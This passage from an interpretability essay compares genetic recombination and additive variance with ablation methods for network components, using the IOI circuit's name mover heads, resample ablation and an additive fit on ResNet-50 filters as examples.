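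Recombination also helps geneticists. It mixes variants from different parents, so each variant occurs in many backgrounds, all of them in real organisms. Nothing similar mixes the activations of a network's components, because the prompt determines all of them together. For example, a name mover head attends to "Mary" on the same prompts on which the S-inhibition heads direct it there, so collecting more prompts of that kind won't separate their effects.

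Switching components on and off at random breaks these correlations, but it produces networks that nobody uses in practice. Resample ablation is closer to recombination because it takes each replacement from a real run, but it risks spoofing. Geneticists get backgrounds that are both realistic and reasonably well mixed, while network researchers usually have to give up one to get the other.

Researchers can, however, copy the comparison between human populations by measuring a component's average effect in two very different sets of contexts. Similar averages would suggest that the context matters little. Comparing noising with denoising is one such test, and whether the results agree depends on the task and the corrupted prompts.

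Finally, thousands of variants influence a typical human trait, while a few attention heads, such as the name movers in the IOI circuit, can dominate a behaviour. One interaction involving these heads can outweigh everything else, and too few other components have effects as large for the errors to average out.

Using smaller components doesn't solve this, because it only makes each separate ablation smaller. If someone splits the name movers into hundreds of features and then removes all of them, the backups will take over just as before. Still, the additive fit to ResNet-50's thousands of filters explained roughly 42% of the variance, which isn't far below the additive shares that geneticists report.
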